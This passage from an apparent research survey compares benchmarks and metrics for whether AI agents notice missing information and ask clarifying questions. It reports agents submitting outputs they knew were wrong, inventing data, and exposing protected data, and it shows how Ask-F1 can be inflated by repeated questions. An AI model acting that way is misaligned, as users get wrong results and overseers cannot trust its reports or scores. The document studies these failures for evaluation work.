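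| Method | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence rating, not kept | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence rating, kept in the history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate rating of the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The separate rating did much better than the other two methods, but always asking would have beaten it on F1 for shopping tasks and nearly matched it for household tasks. F1 doesn't count correct silence on complete tasks, so an agent that always asks can score well. Accuracy does count it, and always asking gets an accuracy of 0.5. The separate rating's accuracy averaged 0.68 on household tasks, so the ratings did carry information about whether a request was complete. On shopping tasks it averaged 0.49, about the same as always asking.

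The shopping average hides large differences between models. GLM-4.7 reached an accuracy of 0.72, while GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.21, far worse than guessing. GPT-OSS-120B asked on about a quarter of the incomplete tasks and, judging by its precision, on roughly four-fifths of the complete ones. It possibly asked on so many complete tasks because those requests list exact attributes, and the agent asks when it can't find a product that has them all.

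It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the two kinds of uncertainty. The new method's prompt tells the agent to be meticulous about anything left open and requires it to ask when the threshold is exceeded. The prompts for the other methods only mention seeking clarification if the goal is ambiguous. The Ambig-SWE results show that changing a prompt's wording alone can have a large effect, so a fair comparison would give all three methods equally insistent instructions.

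The best threshold also varied between models, so a threshold chosen for one may be useless for another. On household tasks, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07.

Asking an agent to rate itself can interfere with its work. Across five benchmarks, average task success was 28.6% with the simplest method and 27.0% with the new one. Matsnev attributes the drop to agents using their reasoning to judge whether the request was clear. With about 2,500 runs per method, this difference could easily be chance, although GPT-5.1 dropped more sharply on simulated websites, from 32% to 19%. Under all three methods, agents' confidence ratings were also well above their actual success rates. Those ratings measured agents' confidence in their own actions, but the gap is a reason to be wary of their other self-ratings.

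In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues tie uncertainty to the parameters of the tools an agent can call. If a booking tool needs a date and the user gave none, the gap is in a specific parameter with a range of possible values. This makes it easier to separate what the user left open from what the model is unsure about. The approach presumably works less well for a vague bug report, where no parameter corresponds to the missing detail.

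### Gaps that appear only during the work

Many gaps are not visible in the opening request. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in HiL-Bench's database tasks, but only 11% when Trinh and colleagues removed its access to the database and documents.

In one of the database tasks, for example, the user wants to filter by "overall" rating, but the database has seven similarly labelled rating columns. The request sounds clear on its own, so the agent can find the gap only by opening the database.

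The drop was smallest for contradictions, which make up 13% of the blockers in the database tasks and 31% in the code-repair tasks. The drop might therefore be smaller on code repair, but Trinh and colleagues ran the experiment only on the database tasks.

The fall from 61% to 11% isn't purely a loss of noticing, either, because an agent must also ask precisely enough to resolve a blocker. The model behind ask_human() rejects questions that are too broad. An agent that hasn't seen the seven columns might suspect that "overall rating" needs defining but still ask too vaguely to get an answer.

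Still, the drop is large enough to limit what a prompt-only test can show. If researchers had shown Claude Opus 4.6 only the requests, they would have missed most of the gaps it found while working. They might also have marked it wrong for calling a request complete when nothing in the request suggested that information was missing.

More context doesn't always help an agent notice a gap. When Su and Cardie gave models retrieved passages along with the questions, the models became more likely to call a question clear and no better overall at recognising ambiguous ones. A passage that answers one reading of a question can make the other readings easy to overlook. Trinh and colleagues saw something similar on database tasks, where confusing documentation led agents to settle on the wrong table, column or definition.

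Ambig-SWE and Matsnev's benchmarks both give a false positive rate, but their gaps are in the opening request. HiL-Bench's gaps appear later, but it has no false positive rate. Giving agents the ask_human() tool in its full-information runs would make it possible to measure one.

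## Does an agent that notices a gap go on to ask?

An agent can write in its reasoning that a task is impossible as described and still submit an answer without asking a question. Such runs are the best evidence that noticing a gap and asking about it are separate stages. Trinh and colleagues used an LLM judge to sort more than 3,600 failures in HiL-Bench by area (tool use, logic or alignment) and by type. In an alignment failure, the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up to finish the task. One type of alignment failure, "self-assessment", covers runs in which the agent had explicit evidence that its output was wrong and submitted it anyway. The standard example from the database tasks is Claude Opus 4.6 reasoning that the request was impossible and then returning an empty result.

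The table gives the self-assessment share of each model's alignment failures on database tasks.

| Model | Without the question tool | With the question tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% (9 of 20) | 40% (8 of 20) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% (4 of 22) | 31% (11 of 35) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 20% (5 of 25) | 35% (12 of 34) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 20% (3 of 15) | 29% (6 of 21) |

Trinh and colleagues emphasise the 45%, which is more than twice the rate of any other model. But with 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%. The agent also had no one to ask in those runs, so it could at most stop and report the problem. The right-hand column is a better measure of asking, and there Claude Opus 4.6 is barely ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex.

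The judge read only failed runs, so the sample excludes any run in which Claude Opus 4.6 noticed every gap, asked about each one and then solved the task. This means even the 40% isn't the share of all noticed gaps that the model failed to ask about.

The label also covers more than noticing missing information. Trinh and colleagues read the self-assessment runs from the code-repair tasks and found none in which the agent described the task as infeasible. Instead, agents submitted code that had failed its tests, and GPT-5.3 Codex resubmitted several times after a review step prompted it to reconsider. A failed test shows that the code is wrong, but not that the request lacks a requirement. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model that described a task as infeasible, which is better evidence of a difference between models than the percentages are.

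On database tasks without the question tool, the judge attributed most of the GPT models' logic failures to wrong beliefs (89% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 76% for GPT-5.4 Pro, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6). In one run, the documentation stated that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the production database, but GPT-5.4 used it anyway to represent "stable economic conditions". Each database task has about four blockers. With the tool, the two GPT models asked an average of 1.0 and 1.7 questions per task, while Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5.

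Trinh and colleagues conclude that the GPT models rarely notice missing information, so being able to ask makes little difference to them. That is plausible, but the "wrong beliefs" label also includes mistakes an agent could make with complete information, such as misunderstanding how a database command works.

### Same gaps, different ask rates

Failure labels depend on a judge's reading of the agent's reasoning. A more direct approach is to keep the missing information the same and see whether something else changes how often agents ask. Pu and colleagues gave five models a question tool and recorded the share of runs in which each used it. (They did not report Claude Opus 4.5 on code repair.)

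| Model | External tools (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Models differ widely in how often they ask on the same variants, and a single model's rate can differ just as much between benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of its office runs but 11% of its code-repair runs. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, kinds of gap and harness, so the difference has no single obvious cause.

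Not asking was sometimes reasonable on code repair, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of those variants with no one to ask. But it solved only 48% of the 31 variants labelled outcome-critical, even with three attempts and a user who had the missing detail, compared with 96% of the complete versions. We can't tell from the ask rate whether it noticed that anything was missing.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told the agent about the user. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the MCP-Atlas variants, either with no note about the user or with one of three notes added to its instructions. Over 300 runs, the agent asked 266 questions when the note described a supervisor sitting in a live session, waiting to answer questions. It asked 241 when the note described a user who was working on other tasks but available, and 124 when the note described a very busy executive who "should not be disturbed"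 unless the agent would otherwise get the facts wrong. With no note, it asked 186.

The description of the user more than doubled the number of questions, although the gaps were the same. But the notes also contain instructions. The supervisor note ends "Do not guess", and the executive note tells the agent to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. "Do not guess" might also make an agent read the request more carefully, in which case some of the extra questions came from noticing more gaps.

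The agent took account of how much a gap mattered. It asked 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical variants with the supervisor note and 0.22 on benign variants with the executive note, with the other combinations in between. But with the executive note, it probably skipped some important questions and assumed the answers, because being able to ask raised its average checkpoint score by only 16.7 points, compared with 25.6 with the supervisor note.

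The way an agent organises its work had a smaller effect. Pu and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on the office variants with four prompting strategies. It asked in 80% of runs when made to write a plan before acting, and in 68–73% with the other three strategies. The researchers suggest that planning reveals more uncertainty. But with planning, the agent asked most often on benign variants (88%, against 77% on outcome-critical ones), while with the other strategies it asked least often on benign variants (55–61%). There are only 15 benign office variants, but planning seems to have led the agent to ask about details it could have managed without.

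Small differences between LHAW's ask rates mean little, because the published numbers are slightly inconsistent. The main results give GPT-5.2 an ask rate of 87% on office tasks, but the comparison of strategies gives 73% for what appears to be the same set-up, with identical success scores. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas, asking in 73% of 300 runs with 1.11 questions each would make about 243 questions, but the reported total is 186. Discrepancies of this size are too small to account for a contrast like 0% against 81%.

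### The harness

*AM-Bench* ran five models in each of four harnesses and recorded whether the agent explicitly asked the user for information or permission at any point. Nobody answered, so the rates reflect the agent's inclination to ask, unaffected by useful replies. Averaged over the six kinds of incomplete task, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness, 10.7% in Codex, 9.5% in NanoBot and 8.5% in OpenClaw.

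NullClaw accounts for nearly all of the difference between harnesses in those averages, which is why the harness seems to matter more than the model. Without NullClaw, the standard deviation is 0.9 percentage points for the harness averages and 2.7 for the model averages. NullClaw's effect also depends heavily on which model it runs.

| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
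| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 8.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in nearly half of its runs in the NullClaw harness but in only 3% in OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, asked most often in OpenClaw. An ask rate reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro without naming the harness could therefore be off by a factor of 16.

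Agents in NullClaw asked more often than agents in the other harnesses, by 17.0 percentage points on incomplete tasks and 6.3 points on complete ones. Much of the additional asking therefore depended on information being missing. *AM-Bench* doesn't test which feature of NullClaw causes the difference.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* offers a possible explanation for harness effects. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 routine infrastructure jobs, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a deployment, each worded in 32 ways. The agents work without supervision, and a run counts as asking only if the agent took no recorded action and ended with a question that a user could answer. *AM-Bench* also counts an agent that asks and then carries on, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

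Codex-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, an independent harness. In OpenCode, it more often stopped after a plan or dry run without asking anything (25.7% of runs, against 18.6% in Codex), and it also acted more often (about 57%, against 48%). So in some cases where it would have asked in Codex, it stopped without asking in OpenCode, and in others it probably guessed.

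*Coding Agents Are Guessing* conjectures that Codex makes asking easier by offering an explicit tool for it. If so, the benefit varies. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 38.3% in OpenCode, a much smaller difference. DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7% of its OpenCode runs, so the model clearly matters too. The Codex harness did not stand out in *AM-Bench*, but that benchmark ran it in non-interactive mode, which may discourage questions. Adding a question tool to OpenCode and changing nothing else would test the conjecture directly.

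### Which gaps prompt a question

Agents are much more likely to ask about some gaps than others. *AM-Bench* gives these ask rates, averaged over all models and harnesses:

| Affected information | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Context | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Constraints | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The agent asked in fewer than a third of runs when the request had no goal, even though it had nothing to produce. When the goal was merely ambiguous, the agent could pick one reading and proceed, and the ask rate was less than half as high. Liu and colleagues similarly found that models rarely questioned a meaningless task if recent events suggested an obvious next step.

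Agents asked least often when restrictions were missing, in about one run in twenty. A missing restriction does not stop an agent from completing its task, so the agent has little reason to suspect a gap. *AM-Bench* found that GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness exposed protected data in 134 of 141 runs with missing restrictions, and completed the task in 119 of those. The warnings in the tool descriptions were also missing, so the low rate of asking is probably due more to agents not noticing the gap than to reluctance to ask.

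Agents had less excuse for not asking about ambiguous constraints, because those requests still contained a restriction. They asked in only 5.8% of runs across all tasks of this type. In the meeting-scheduling task, the agent must not retrieve "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", but the tool descriptions present two restricted files as part of the submission process. The agent can see this conflict and could settle it by asking. However, the scheduling request also includes an instruction to decide whether one of the files is needed, so an agent that decided without asking was following instructions.

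UnderSpecBench varies three properties of a request separately: how clearly it states the action, how precisely it identifies the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. According to *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, agents asked steadily more often as the target became less certain, for example when "the old one" could refer to several branches. Making the action vaguer had a less regular effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30%, 34%, 63% and 50% of runs across the four levels of action clarity, from clearest to vaguest.

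The proposed explanation is that when the target is uncertain, the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the user means, while a vague intention gives it nothing specific to ask about. The figures partly fit this. Between the last two levels, Claude Haiku 4.5's ask rate fell by 13.5 points and the share of runs in which it acted rose by about 8 points. But the vaguer wordings also add signs that the agent is working on a live system, so vagueness isn't the only thing that changes.

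In UnderSpecBench, the potential damage from a mistake made little difference to whether agents asked or acted. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 42% of runs when a mistake would be contained and 47% when it would spread to shared systems. Across all five combinations of model and harness, agents acted in 65.5% of runs in the first case and 64.0% in the second. An agent deciding whether to ask should consider both the burden of interrupting someone and the harm a mistake could do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded strongly when Pu and colleagues stated the burden explicitly, while the agents in UnderSpecBench hardly responded to the potential harm, which they had to infer from the request.

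### What an ask rate implies about noticing

The relation between asking and noticing can be written as an equation. Suppose an agent notices the gap in a share n of incomplete tasks and asks in a share q of those. In the remaining tasks, it asks out of habit in a share h. Its ask rate a is then

a = n × q + (1 − n) × h

An ask rate alone doesn't show how often an agent notices a gap, how often it asks after noticing one, or how often it asks out of habit. Even if the agent never asks out of habit, the 4.9% ask rate for missing constraints could mean that it notices 5% of the gaps and asks a question for 98% of those, or that it notices 98% and asks a question for 5% of those.

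Complete tasks help with one of the unknowns, because any question there is presumably habitual. If the agent is equally prone to needless questions when it overlooks a gap, its false positive rate can stand in for h. And since q cannot exceed 1, the equation gives a minimum for noticing:

n ≥ (a − h) / (1 − h)

In Ambig-SWE, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 with the neutral prompt asked on 56% of shortened issues and 8% of complete ones, so it noticed that something was missing in at least 52% of the shortened ones. It may have noticed in all of them, because an agent can notice a gap and not ask. For the same reason, a low ask rate doesn't show that an agent rarely notices gaps.

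The minimum applies to a particular set-up, but comparing set-ups can suggest what a model can do. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 47.3% in NullClaw, so it was probably capable of recognising more than a few of the gaps it passed over in OpenClaw. It may still have failed to notice them there, because a harness also controls what the model sees.

The ask rate also counts each run once, however many gaps the task has. GPT-5.3 Codex averaged one question per database task in HiL-Bench. If it had asked exactly one question in every run, its ask rate would have been 100%, but it would have left about three of the four blockers in each task unmentioned.

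Measuring q directly would require looking at the runs where the agent didn't ask. LHAW and HiL-Bench record what information is missing, so a judge could check whether the agent's reasoning mentions the gap before it carries on. The share of mentioned gaps that led to a question would be an estimate of q, though only for gaps the agent wrote down.

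## How are questions scored against what is missing?

An ask rate treats an agent that asks one good question the same as an agent that asks fifty poor ones. To tell them apart, researchers compare each question with a record of what is missing. In HiL-Bench, that record is the list of blockers. Trinh and colleagues calculate three figures:

question precision = questions that target a recorded blocker / all questions asked

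blocker recall = blockers resolved / all blockers recorded

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Low precision means that the agent wastes the user's time. Low recall means that it leaves gaps open and has to guess. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a task with five blockers and an agent that asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. The agent's recall is 4/5 = 80% and its precision is 4/50 = 8%, so

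Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 14.5%

An ordinary average would have given 44%.

The four models in the main comparison scored as follows:

| Model | Tasks | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | database | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | database | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | database | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | database | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
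| GPT-5.3-Codex | code repair | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | code repair | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | code repair | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | code repair | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |

More than half of the GPT models' questions concerned a blocker, but the models asked so few that most blockers went unresolved. On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved almost as many blockers as Claude Opus 4.6 but asked more questions per task (6.6, compared with 4.5). Claude Opus 4.6 asked a similar number of questions on code repair (4.7 per task), but its precision was half as high there, and most of those questions did not concern a blocker.

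Models with similar Ask-F1 scores can ask questions very differently. On code repair, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 are only about three points apart, but one asks few questions and is accurate, while the other asks many, most of which miss the information it needs. GPT-5.5, which appears only in the paper's longer leaderboard, had the highest Ask-F1 in both domains (59% on database tasks and 48% on code repair).

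Precision describes only the questions an agent asks. Recall also falls when the agent overlooks a blocker or notices it but doesn't ask about it, so low recall alone isn't evidence of badly worded questions.

The published Ask-F1 values match the harmonic mean of each model's overall precision and recall in a domain, which can differ from the average of its task scores. If every task has the same number of blockers, an agent that asks perfect questions on half of the tasks and none on the rest would get 67% by this method, compared with 50% if its task scores were averaged.

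### When is one more question worth asking?

If every hit resolves a new blocker, the formula becomes much simpler. For h hits, n questions and k blockers, precision is h/n and recall is h/k, so

Ask-F1 = 2 × (h/n) × (h/k) / (h/n + h/k) = 2h / (n + k)

In the 50-question example, this gives 8/55, or 14.5% again.

Now suppose the agent is considering one more question, which has a probability p of hitting an unresolved blocker. Its expected score after asking is 2(h + p) / (n + k + 1). This is higher than its current score when

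p > h / (n + k) = Ask-F1 / 2

Asking another question raises the expected score if its chance of a hit is more than half the current score. That threshold is at most 50%, so an agent can sometimes raise its expected score by asking a question that is more likely to miss than hit.

On database tasks, the threshold is about 29% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11% for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex presumably asked its most promising questions first, so its next question would have a lower chance than its average of 55%. But asking would reduce its score only if that chance fell below about a fifth of the average.

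The threshold also falls as an agent does worse. After 50 questions and four hits, it is only 7%, so the agent would still gain from a 51st question with a one-in-ten chance of a hit. The harmonic mean, which Trinh and colleagues say prevents agents from gaming the score by asking many questions, does give such agents low scores, but it gives an agent that is already doing badly little reason to stop. A fixed penalty per question, weighed against the value of closing a gap, would apply the same standard to every agent.

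Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, which also affects how it ranks agents. Suppose the agent with 50 questions had found the fifth blocker too. Its score would be 10/55, or 18%. An agent that resolves one blocker with its only question scores 2/6, or 33%, even though it can't pass the task with four blockers still open. F2, a standard variant that gives recall more weight, equals 5h / (n + 4k) and reverses the order, with 36% for the agent that asked 50 questions and 24% for the one that asked a single question. Which ranking is right depends on whether the user would rather answer 50 questions or receive the wrong result.

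### What counts as a hit

Trinh and colleagues give the model behind ask_human() rules for questions that are hard to score. A question that covers the general topic without isolating the gap does not count. A question that only partly overlaps with a blocker counts if a helpful person would naturally resolve the blocker in reply. A question that covers two blockers counts as a hit only for the one it targets most directly, and the other stays unresolved.

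The rule about broad questions keeps an agent from asking for "any further requirements" and receiving all the answers at once. It can also be stricter than a real colleague would be, since a colleague might answer a vague question with a useful hint or ask what the agent meant. The rule about double questions keeps the blockers independent, but it means an agent should split a two-part question into two calls, even if the user would rather answer both parts together.

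Under the formula, a repeated question about a resolved blocker still counts as relevant, so it raises precision without changing recall. The agent that asked 50 questions, four of them relevant, could ask 46 more that only repeat those four. Its precision would then be 52% (50 relevant questions out of 96), and its Ask-F1 would rise from 14.5% to 63%, although it would have learned nothing new and nearly doubled the number of questions the user has to answer.

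This loophole doesn't seem to have affected the published scores. If agents had often repeated successful questions, and the benchmark had counted the repeats, relevant questions would have outnumbered resolved blockers. But the two numbers agree closely for all four models in both domains. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, asked 4.5 questions per database task, of which 54.3%, or 2.4, were relevant. It resolved 61.2% of about four blockers, which is also 2.4. Trinh and colleagues penalise duplicates in their training reward. Counting only the first hit on each blocker would close the loophole in the metric too, and would make the formula 2h / (n + k) exact.

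Precision also depends on how complete the record is. If an agent asks about a real uncertainty that the annotators didn't list, the question counts as a miss, just like a pointless one. The audits make this less likely but can't rule it out, especially in a large codebase, where an agent may find a decision that nobody anticipated.

### Counting turns instead of questions

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, measure the burden on the user by the number of conversation turns the agent needs. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of 750 programming problems in three ways, by removing the goal, removing constraints or replacing a precise term with a vague one ("sort the list" becomes "organize the list"). They instruct the agent to ask when something is unclear, and a simulated user replies from a prepared script.

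Their Key Question Coverage is the share of the user's key intentions that the agent's questions cover:

Key Question Coverage = key intentions covered / all key intentions

This is a form of recall. Nothing in the formula discourages agents from asking too many poor questions, although Li, Wu and Chang say that it does. An agent that listed every question it could think of would probably score close to 100%.

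Two other metrics deal with efficiency. Average Turns to Clarify takes every missing constraint that the agent managed to clarify and averages the turn in which it did so. Efficiency-Adjusted Recall gives partial credit for late answers:

Efficiency-Adjusted Recall = (1 / number of missing constraints) × sum of 1 / log₂(turn + 1) over the clarified ones

A constraint clarified in the first turn earns 1, in the second 0.63 and in the third 0.5. An unclarified constraint earns nothing.

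These metrics can rank the same behaviour quite differently from Ask-F1. The table scores three invented agents under both sets of rules on a task with four gaps.

| What the agent does | Ask-F1 | Average Turns to Clarify (lower is better) | Efficiency-Adjusted Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about all four gaps in one message | 40% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Asks about one gap per turn, four times | 100% | 2.5 | 0.64 |
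| Asks about one gap, then stops | 40% | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Under HiL-Bench's rules, the combined message earns at most one hit, so it scores no better than a single question. Average Turns to Clarify doesn't distinguish these two agents either, because it doesn't count what an agent failed to clarify. Efficiency-Adjusted Recall gives all three agents different scores.

The difference partly reflects the tasks. ClarEval's problems are short, and the whole request is visible from the start, so an agent can ask its questions together. In HiL-Bench, many gaps appear only during the work, so an agent that saved up its questions would have to rely on assumptions until it asked.

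The published results show why turns and recall should be read together. Aider-GPT5, a code-editing tool running GPT-5, needed an average of 1.58 turns but clarified only 40% of the missing constraints, while Claude Opus 4.1 needed 1.90 turns and clarified 93%. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder both clarified 64%, but took 2.40 and 1.65 turns respectively. When asked to "organize" a list by its ID field, Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and needed three turns to reach the sort order. GPT-5 Coder asked in its first message whether "organize" meant sorting, and in which direction.

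The paper's values for Efficiency-Adjusted Recall are approximations. They match values calculated from each agent's average recall and average number of turns, although the definition requires crediting each constraint separately. For the agent in the table that asks one question per turn, this shortcut would give 0.55 instead of 0.64, so it can understate the score of an agent that gets its answers over several turns.

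The Key Question Coverage results are harder to interpret. All eleven agents scored lower over a whole conversation than on a single reply, with GPT5-Coder falling from 87% to 53%. But coverage can't shrink as a conversation continues, because every intention covered in the first message stays covered. The agents must have asked different first questions in the two settings, or the scoring must have differed, and either would make the comparison unreliable. Li, Wu and Chang conclude from this comparison that asking at the start and asking during a dialogue are distinct skills. The paper also prints identical breakdowns by type of ambiguity for two metrics, so at least one breakdown is probably wrong.

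### Problems where the right question is known

Matching free-form questions to a record always involves some judgment. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) avoids this by giving the model a list of possible questions and checking which one it picks. Logic alone determines the right choice in each problem.

Each problem consists of variables, rules that connect them, some known values and a target to work out. One example is a sum about Janet, who had some eggs and ate one. How many are left? The rule is

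eggs left = eggs at the start − eggs eaten

The problem gives the number of eggs Janet ate but not the number she started with, so the right question is how many she had at the start. Asking how many she ate would score nothing because that number is given, and the option "No questions needed" is also wrong.

Li, Kim and Wang restrict QuestBench to problems where one more value is enough to find the target. There may be several right questions. For example, if an arrival time depends on the departure time, which depends on when breakfast ended, the agent can ask about either. A problem with several missing values reduces to this kind once the agent has asked all but one of the necessary questions. They therefore treat accuracy on QuestBench as an upper limit on accuracy for problems that need several questions.

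GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models from 2024 and early 2025 chose a right question on over 80% of the school maths problems, but the best accuracy on logic and planning was only 40–50%. Part of the difference may come from the number of options, which averaged 3.5 in maths, 38 in logic and 46 in planning. Picking at random without repeats would take about 6 tries on average to find a right question in logic and 18.5 in planning, so the models did much better than chance. They sometimes couldn't tell which fact a problem lacked even when they could solve the complete version.

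The drawback of this certainty is that a model in QuestBench only has to recognise a good question, whereas an agent in HiL-Bench has to come up with one, usually after searching through files or tables for the gap. QuestBench also excludes requests with several plausible meanings, which are common in HiL-Bench. Because the model chooses only one question, QuestBench can't measure whether it asks too many.

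### Valuing a question by its answer

A question can be about a recorded gap and still not help, for example if the agent didn't need the answer. In *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, Toles, Huang and Yu (2025) therefore score a question by how much its answer improves the final result. Their test, HotpotQA-FLM, uses trivia questions that require combining two or more facts. One asks when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes" was born. The supplied facts name him as Terry Riley, but Toles and colleagues delete the one that gives his birth date.

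The model under test sees the incomplete facts and asks one question. A small language model answers by picking one fact from a set that contains the deleted fact, the other relevant facts and about 39 irrelevant ones. Another copy of that small model then tries to answer the trivia question with the chosen fact added. Toles and colleagues compare its score, based on word overlap with the correct answer, with its scores on the incomplete and complete sets of facts:

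recovery = 100 × (score after asking − score with the fact missing) / (score with all facts − score with the fact missing)

On a test set of 400 examples, the small model scored 53.0 with a fact missing and 71.7 with all the facts. With the answers to GPT-4o's questions it scored 61.6, recovering 46% of the lost points. Questions written by one of the researchers recovered 84%. A dummy program that repeated the trivia question recovered 30%, probably because the answering model tends to select facts that share words with the question. Much of GPT-4o's 46% therefore required no skill at finding the gap.

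A model can obtain the missing fact more often without visibly improving more answers. Toles and colleagues trained a small model, Alexpaca, on questions that had drawn out the deleted fact. On the test set, Alexpaca obtained the deleted fact 189 times, compared with 145 for GPT-4o, but its questions improved only 72 final answers, compared with GPT-4o's 80. The difference of eight could easily be chance. Still, obtaining the fact 44 more times brought no visible gain, and a metric like blocker recall would have ranked Alexpaca clearly ahead.

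Other facts can also replace the missing one. When GPT-4o was used instead as the answering model, it returned the deleted fact for less than half of the human-written questions, yet recovery was 88%. A strict comparison with the record would have marked most of those exchanges as failures. HiL-Bench should have less of this problem because its reviewers reject blockers whose resolution is available elsewhere.

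Scoring by benefit also has drawbacks. Only about 28% of the examples can improve. In the rest, the small model either answers correctly without the deleted fact or fails even with more help, so even a perfect question gets no credit. The score also depends on which model uses the answer. The same human-written questions recovered 84% of the lost score when the small model gave the final answers but 62% when GPT-4o did, so recovery measures question quality and use of the answer together. Toles and colleagues also allow only one question and don't penalize asking, so their score has no equivalent of precision.

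### Questions the agent could answer itself, and questions nobody can answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how much information agents drew from the simulated user in Ambig-SWE. They converted the shortened issue, before and after the user's answers, into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and calculated the distance between the two. Qwen 3 Coder scored 0.179 with an average of 6.02 questions per issue. Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost as high (0.171) with a third fewer questions (4.03). Llama 3.1 70B asked the fewest questions (2.61) and scored lowest (0.101), partly because its questions were too general. The distance doesn't reflect how important the new information is, so a long answer about a minor point may raise the score more than the one line that explains the bug.

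Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this efficiency to the Claude Sonnet models exploring the code before they ask. Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, including about details visible in the code. Agents can find file locations by searching, which makes them a convenient check for unnecessary questions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got file locations from the user on 9% of issues and Claude Sonnet 4 on 12%, compared with 19% for Qwen 3 Coder and about 30% for Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1 70B.

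All agents were instructed to ask questions as their first step, which complicates this comparison because the models that asked immediately were following the prompt. Qwen 3 Coder also had a compulsory question phase, so it couldn't explore first. Agents were limited to three exchanges with the user, so one that asked six questions interrupted the user at most three times. This limit encourages agents to put several questions into each message.

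Some questions went beyond what the user knew. The simulated user plays the person who reported the bug and replies "I don't have that information" when the report and its attached notes don't cover something. Deepseek-v2 often got this reply when it asked about implementation details. For instance, in an issue about inherited documentation, it asked whether any existing tests demonstrated the problem. The Claude Sonnet models asked more about what the software did wrong, which a bug reporter is likely to know.

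HiL-Bench's precision doesn't distinguish between questions the agent could have settled by reading the code and questions the user can't answer, since both receive the reply "irrelevant question". Two agents with 50% precision might therefore need different improvements. One might need to search more before asking, while the other might need to consider what the user is likely to know. Evaluators could report the two kinds of question separately, but they would first have to decide who the user is, since a maintainer of the project could probably have told Deepseek-v2 about the tests.

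## How far can language models be trusted as judge and as user?

In most of these benchmarks, language models play the user and judge the agent's questions, so their mistakes affect the agent's score. Researchers have tested LLM judges most thoroughly at matching questions to recorded gaps. There is less evidence that judges can rate the quality of a question or label what went wrong in a run, or that a simulated user behaves like a real one.

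### Matching a question to a recorded gap

In HiL-Bench, ask_human() runs on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Trinh and colleagues use a frozen version so that other researchers can reproduce the scores. The model acts as both judge and user. If it accepts a question, the agent gets credit for the question and receives the recorded resolution.

To test the judge, Trinh and colleagues had two people label agents' questions as relevant or irrelevant to each blocker, and a third person settled disagreements. The judge reached 97% precision and 91% recall. In other words, people agreed with 97% of its acceptances, and it accepted 91% of the questions that people considered relevant. (These figures describe the judge, not how well any agent asks.)

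When the judge rejects a relevant question, the agent's question precision falls and it doesn't get information it needs to pass the task. Suppose an agent asks one good question about each of four blockers, and the judge accepts each with a probability of 91%. The agent then receives all four answers only 69% of the time (0.91⁴). It could rephrase a rejected question, but the rejection still lowers its precision, and the reply "irrelevant question" may lead it to drop the subject.

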